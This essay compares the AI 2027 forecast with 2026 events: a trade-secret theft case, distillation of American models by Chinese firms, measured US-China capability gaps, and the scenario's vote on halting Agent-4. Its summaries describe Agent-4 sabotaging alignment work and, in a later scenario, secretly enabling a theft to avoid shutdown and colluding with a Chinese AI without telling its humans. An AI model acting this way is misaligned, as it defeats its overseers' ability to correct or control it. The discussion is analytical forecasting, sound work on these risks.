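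In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he found too little evidence that Ding had intended or known that the thefts would benefit the Chinese government. He upheld the trade-secret convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the thefts "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Ding is appealing, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported in October. Hess's *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (2026) reports that the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him that month.

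Ding's case resembles the scenario's steady leak of secrets more than the theft of Agent-2. He took plans instead of a model, and the prosecution couldn't prove that he was working for Beijing. But he stole them from Google, the company that Dean thought might have the best security, without an intelligence agency's help. An insider acting for commercial reasons is one of the threats a company at SL3 should be able to handle.

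### The distillation campaigns

Chinese companies have also learned from American models without breaking in. They use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

In a joint advisory in September 2026, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of "industrial-scale" distillation (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies believe the six companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' AI strategy and say Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was an important source of training data for Moonshot's Kimi-K3.

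In their case against DeepSeek, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the American sources for R1 and V3, but both were released months after R1. The agencies may be counting later updates to DeepSeek's models, but those two American models can't explain why the original R1 was so good.

Anthropic told the Senate Banking Committee that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to send Claude about 28.8 million queries between April and June 2026. *28.8 Million Queries* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the operators wanted Claude's answers and didn't need to steal the model.

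Chinese officials had already defended distillation at a July meeting with American officials in Chengdu. According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), they called it a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reported that by September, China was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain its AI models.

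The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described it as one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the answer, because the United States could hope to restore its lead by stopping distillation if it is the main reason, and Chinese developers want credit for their own work.

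Chinese research papers show that distillation is useful, but not how much of the progress it accounts for. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to improve an existing Alibaba model. They warned that developers who rely too much on distillation could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

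### Whether distillation can replace theft

Distillation can keep a company like DeepCent close to the best public American models, but it won't work on Agent-2, because OpenBrain keeps that model for its own research and outsiders can't query it. DeepCent would still need spies or hackers to get an unreleased model.

Even when a model is public, a competitor gains less from its answers than from its weights. Reuters notes that distillation, which means training a new model on those answers, can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The new model learns only the skills that the competitor's questions happened to draw out. Someone who steals the weights gets all of the model's abilities at once and can continue training from there, as DeepCent does with Agent-2.

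On the other hand, a company can repeat distillation with every new model a competitor releases. Even SL5 security wouldn't prevent this, because RAND's levels measure protection against theft, and the distiller is using a service that the developer sells. The American agencies instead recommend that developers look for suspicious accounts, share information with each other and subtly alter the answers they give suspected distillers.

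In July 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of Agent-3 that is still better than the typical OpenBrain employee. DeepCent's best model at that point is an improved Agent-2. If DeepCent could collect Agent-3-mini's answers on the scale of the campaigns against Claude, it could learn from a newer generation of OpenBrain model without a second theft. *AI 2027* doesn't explore this possibility, so it may overstate how quickly DeepCent falls behind once it loses access to OpenBrain's weights.

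## Late 2027: the two-month gap and the decision to race

In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4. The main argument against stopping is that DeepCent is only two months behind. The lag changes over the course of the story:

| When | DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain |
|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months |
| August to October 2027 | Two months |
| November 2027 (race ending) | Three months |
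| December 2027 (slowdown ending) | None |

### What a two-month lag means

In August 2027, DeepCent's AIs give it a progress multiplier of 10, meaning it makes as much algorithmic progress in one month as human researchers would make in 10. OpenBrain reached that multiplier in June, so DeepCent is roughly two months behind. But OpenBrain's multiplier is now 25, so at these rates its lead grows each month by 15 months of human-pace research.

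The lag can therefore stay at two months while the difference in research grows. If OpenBrain's multiplier rises steadily from 10 to 25 between June and August, its two-month lead is worth about 35 months of human-pace research. According to *AI 2027*, Agent-4 raises the multiplier to 50 in September, and it reaches about 70 before OpenBrain has to decide whether to shut the model down. A two-month lead in October is then worth around eight years. Those years would probably not be equally productive, because OpenBrain is approaching the limits of Agent-4's design.

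If DeepCent kept its August multiplier of 10, it would also need more than two months to catch up, because 35 months' worth of progress would take it three and a half months. Its multiplier would rise along the way, but it has only half of OpenBrain's compute. If OpenBrain had stopped completely in August, its lead would probably have lasted between two and three and a half months.

### The vote on Agent-4

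The evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial. When researchers add random noise to copies of the model, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging them and the noise interfered. Tools that read its internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and AI takeover surprisingly often. The safety team proposes going back to Agent-3 and using it to design a more transparent successor. OpenBrain's leaders are interested but worry that China would take the lead if only OpenBrain paused.

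In October a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders, joined by India, Israel, Russia and China, hold summits to demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, which hears arguments for and against continuing. Those who want to continue argue that slowing down would sacrifice America's lead unless the government sabotaged DeepCent, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. OpenBrain's chief executive proposes giving Agent-4 extra safety training and monitoring while the company continues at almost full speed.

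The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down in the slowdown ending. DeepCent is two months behind in both, so the outcome depends on two members, whom public pressure or their own fear of misalignment could sway.

The case for continuing also leaves out the White House's plan to give OpenBrain its American rivals' data centres, which the President carries out in the slowdown ending. Safer-1, the model that replaces Agent-4, speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with Agent-4's 70-fold, and DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain by December. OpenBrain then regains the lead because it has five times as much compute. So in the scenario's own terms, America could lose its entire two-month lead and still regain it, but it also had to solve alignment quickly, which nobody on the committee could have counted on.

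### China's offers to stop

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears an argument like the committee's when he talks to people about AI safety. His summary in *How China Thinks About AI* (2026) is that America must slow down, but it can't unless China does, and China won't, so America can't.

In *AI 2027*, China is willing to slow down. It approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty in August, without success. In the race ending, it tries again in November, when DeepCent is three months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use advanced AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that misalignment is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" even though most of the American public supports negotiating.

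In the slowdown ending, the United States and China negotiate in December, when neither country's AI company is ahead. China wants both sides to slow down and is considering war if it can't get that. The diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international regulator.

They also have several ways to check compliance. Inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, which is simple but expensive, or each country could install tamper-resistant monitors on the other's chips. Either side might hide a few data centres, but a hidden site with 5 percent of a country's former compute could do research only about 5 percent as fast. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither fully trusts the technology, so they reach no agreement.

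American leaders refuse a treaty whether DeepCent is two months behind, three months behind or level. They fear losing the lead when DeepCent is close and expect to win when it falls back. A larger American lead would give OpenBrain more time to investigate Agent-4, but it might not make anyone more willing to use that time.

### How far behind Chinese models were in 2026

Measurements of real models mostly support the scenario's figure for mid-2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capability index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months and a range of four to 14 months.

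The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind. Epoch AI also found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. That isn't a comparison between countries, but many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

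Some estimates are much smaller. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has spent 35 years building businesses in China, thinks the gap was once 12 to 14 months and is now only two or three (Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*). Other sources give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford's AI Index put the best Chinese model 2.7 percent behind the best American one. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a gap of around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. Neither percentage can be converted into months, because gaining a few points can take weeks or many months.

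The answer also depends on the test. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it published its own results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). So even in Moonshot's own results, K3 was behind the best American model on most tests.

Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly below the newest American models. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, compared with an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. In the scenario, American officials first take Agent-2 seriously because of its hacking ability, so this gap may matter more than a few points on a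 general index.

The most recent reports disagree about whether the gap between Chinese and American AI is narrowing or widening. In October, Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Moonshot's next model had scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index of general ability. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, attributed China's gains partly to efficiency and partly to alleged distillation. But in late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

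### Why public models may understate the gap

Most of these comparisons cover only models that companies have released, while *AI 2027* measures DeepCent against OpenBrain's best internal model. In May 2027, for example, OpenBrain is already using Agent-3, but its best public model still belongs to the Agent-1 generation. DeepCent has had a copy of Agent-2 since February. If it had released that copy in the spring, tests of public models would have shown China in the lead.

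The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in reality. If American companies keep their best models private longer than Chinese companies do, the true gap is wider than the measured one. Chinese companies may hold models back too, but many compete by releasing their weights for free, which gives them a reason to publish quickly.

Graylin doubts that private models provide a lasting advantage. He points to Anthropic's Mythos, which became known for its hacking ability in the spring of 2026. People without authorisation reportedly gained access to it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could use, soon performed about as well on cybersecurity benchmarks. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both American, so this example is weak evidence of how quickly a Chinese company could catch up.

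The measured lag was seven or eight months, so the real gap in mid-2026 was probably somewhat longer than the scenario's six. The scenario's later two-month gap is harder to test because DeepCent reaches it with the help of a stolen model.

### Whether DeepCent is only a foil

One critic argued in August 2025 that *AI 2027* reads like a funding pitch for OpenAI and that DeepCent is there mainly to reassure readers that OpenBrain will win. The critic also saw no important difference between competing with a Chinese company and competing with another American one. A commenter replied that employees of American companies exchange ideas, and that the President can merge those companies, as he does in the slowdown ending, but has no such power over DeepCent.

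The critic is partly right, since DeepCent never leads in either ending. But DeepCent is dangerous as long as it is close enough to make the Oversight Committee afraid to stop, and the resulting disaster comes from OpenBrain's own model. The complaint about domestic competition is stronger, because American rivals could put the same pressure on OpenBrain even if DeepCent were years behind.

### Whether a lead brings decisive power

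A two-month lead matters only if the leader can use it. In August 2027, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI would leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". This would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can never recover from it.

Graylin doubts that AI will give any country a lasting advantage. He argues that the race has no finish line and that competitors can copy software much more easily than nuclear weapons. Even America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Armed forces are also slow to adopt new models. Approval for the most sensitive American military work can take more than 12 months, and he cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used a Claude model that was 20 months old. A country with superintelligence would have to use it almost immediately in an all-out attack, after which its opponent could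 still retaliate, or the advantage might disappear within weeks or months.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, agrees that the two countries have reasons to keep racing. But he told Thompson that people who work on nuclear security find it hard to believe that superintelligence would give China complete dominance.

These objections are strongest if AI progress stays near its current speed. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes more than four years' worth of algorithmic progress in September 2027 alone, so a lead could matter far more than Graylin's comparison with nuclear weapons suggests. Military approval could still take months unless officials let the AIs bypass it, as they do in the race ending when they speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces.

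In both of the scenario's endings, however, the stronger and weaker AIs make a deal in 2028, and America doesn't win by force. America's lead gets it a better deal only in the slowdown ending, where its AI is loyal. In the race ending its AI is misaligned, so the lead doesn't benefit America at all.

### What Beijing is trying to build

Another objection is that China may not be racing towards superintelligence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026). According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026), their priorities include more efficient models, wider adoption and putting AI into other products, partly because of constraints on Chinese industry. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend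 $650 billion in 2026 alone.

Sheehan gave Thompson a similar account. Xi Jinping sees AI as a way to improve many industries, and China's main AI policy of recent years, "AI+", applies it to fields such as manufacturing and science. Chinese leaders have not been thinking in terms of AGI for nearly as long as American observers, who tend to treat each new result as a sign of how close it is.

Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. According to a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was committed to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economic think tank, told Thompson that Moonshot has the same goal and that other companies talk about AI that improves itself. Chorzempa considers himself an outlier in taking this so seriously. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab argues that Chinese researchers tend to expect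 AGI to emerge slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. In *AI 2027*, it arrives suddenly, through software that improves itself.

Chorzempa also thinks Chinese labs see themselves as fast followers, who can leave the hard problems of alignment and security to the Americans and then use their solutions. DeepCent is in a similar position in the slowdown ending, but it doesn't have OpenBrain's method for building a safer model and could copy it only if OpenBrain shared it.

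The evidence fits DeepCent better than the scenario's Chinese government. At least some Chinese companies want AGI, but Beijing doesn't appear to have made it a national goal, as the scenario's General Secretary does in mid-2026. There are also signs that the American and Chinese governments could cooperate. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported in September that both had expressed concern about AI's dangers, and there has since been talk of joint guardrails between Trump and Xi. In *AI 2027*, the American side isn't interested in such an agreement before the autumn of 2027.

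### How Chinese media presented the scenario

Many Chinese readers first encountered *AI 2027* without DeepCent. Less than a day after the scenario came out, the technology outlet New Intelligence Era published an article about it that later appeared on two large news sites, Sina Finance and The Paper. The article's timeline left out China entirely, including the theft and the race. A video site carried a subtitled interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander that stopped before they discussed the race with China.

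Smaller outlets were less cautious. The blogger Liu Wei described the merger of Chinese research, the theft, and the betrayal by China's AI, but called China "East Big". Another writer, who called the scenario science fiction, covered model theft and Taiwan.

A discussion of the forecast on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, drew about 155,000 views. Several participants said the forecast was biased against China, and some suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. One user took it more seriously because of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions but still criticized it.

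The scenario's website remained accessible in China, so editors and writers may have removed the sensitive parts themselves. Their caution is weak evidence of how Beijing views superintelligence, because a story about Chinese spies and the fall of the Communist Party would be risky to publish whatever the government thought of AI.

### The authors' later scenarios

By early 2026, no real American company had a lead as large as OpenBrain's. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) therefore gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. In this scenario, DeepCent is more than six months behind at the start of 2027 and again steals Agent-2. The American companies worry mostly about each other, which supports the critic who saw nothing special about Chinese competition.

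In this version, Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down. It uses its role in the company's security to secretly let the next Chinese theft succeed. DeepCent's own AI is also misaligned, and the two agree to work together without telling the humans. Agent-4 shares what it knows about algorithms, and DeepCent's model becomes nearly as capable within weeks.

The American government tests Agent-4 and orders OpenBrain to shut it down. Chinese leaders are inclined to believe that the Americans rejected the model because it wouldn't support American global ambitions. In early November, America falls behind China for the first time and doesn't know why. DeepCent now threatens to win, but it is ahead only because an American AI wanted to escape.

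In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what the group thinks should happen. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China make a verifiable deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI improves itself faster than people can control. Under the deal, neither country has to slow down alone and trust the other to follow. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade spent solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible.
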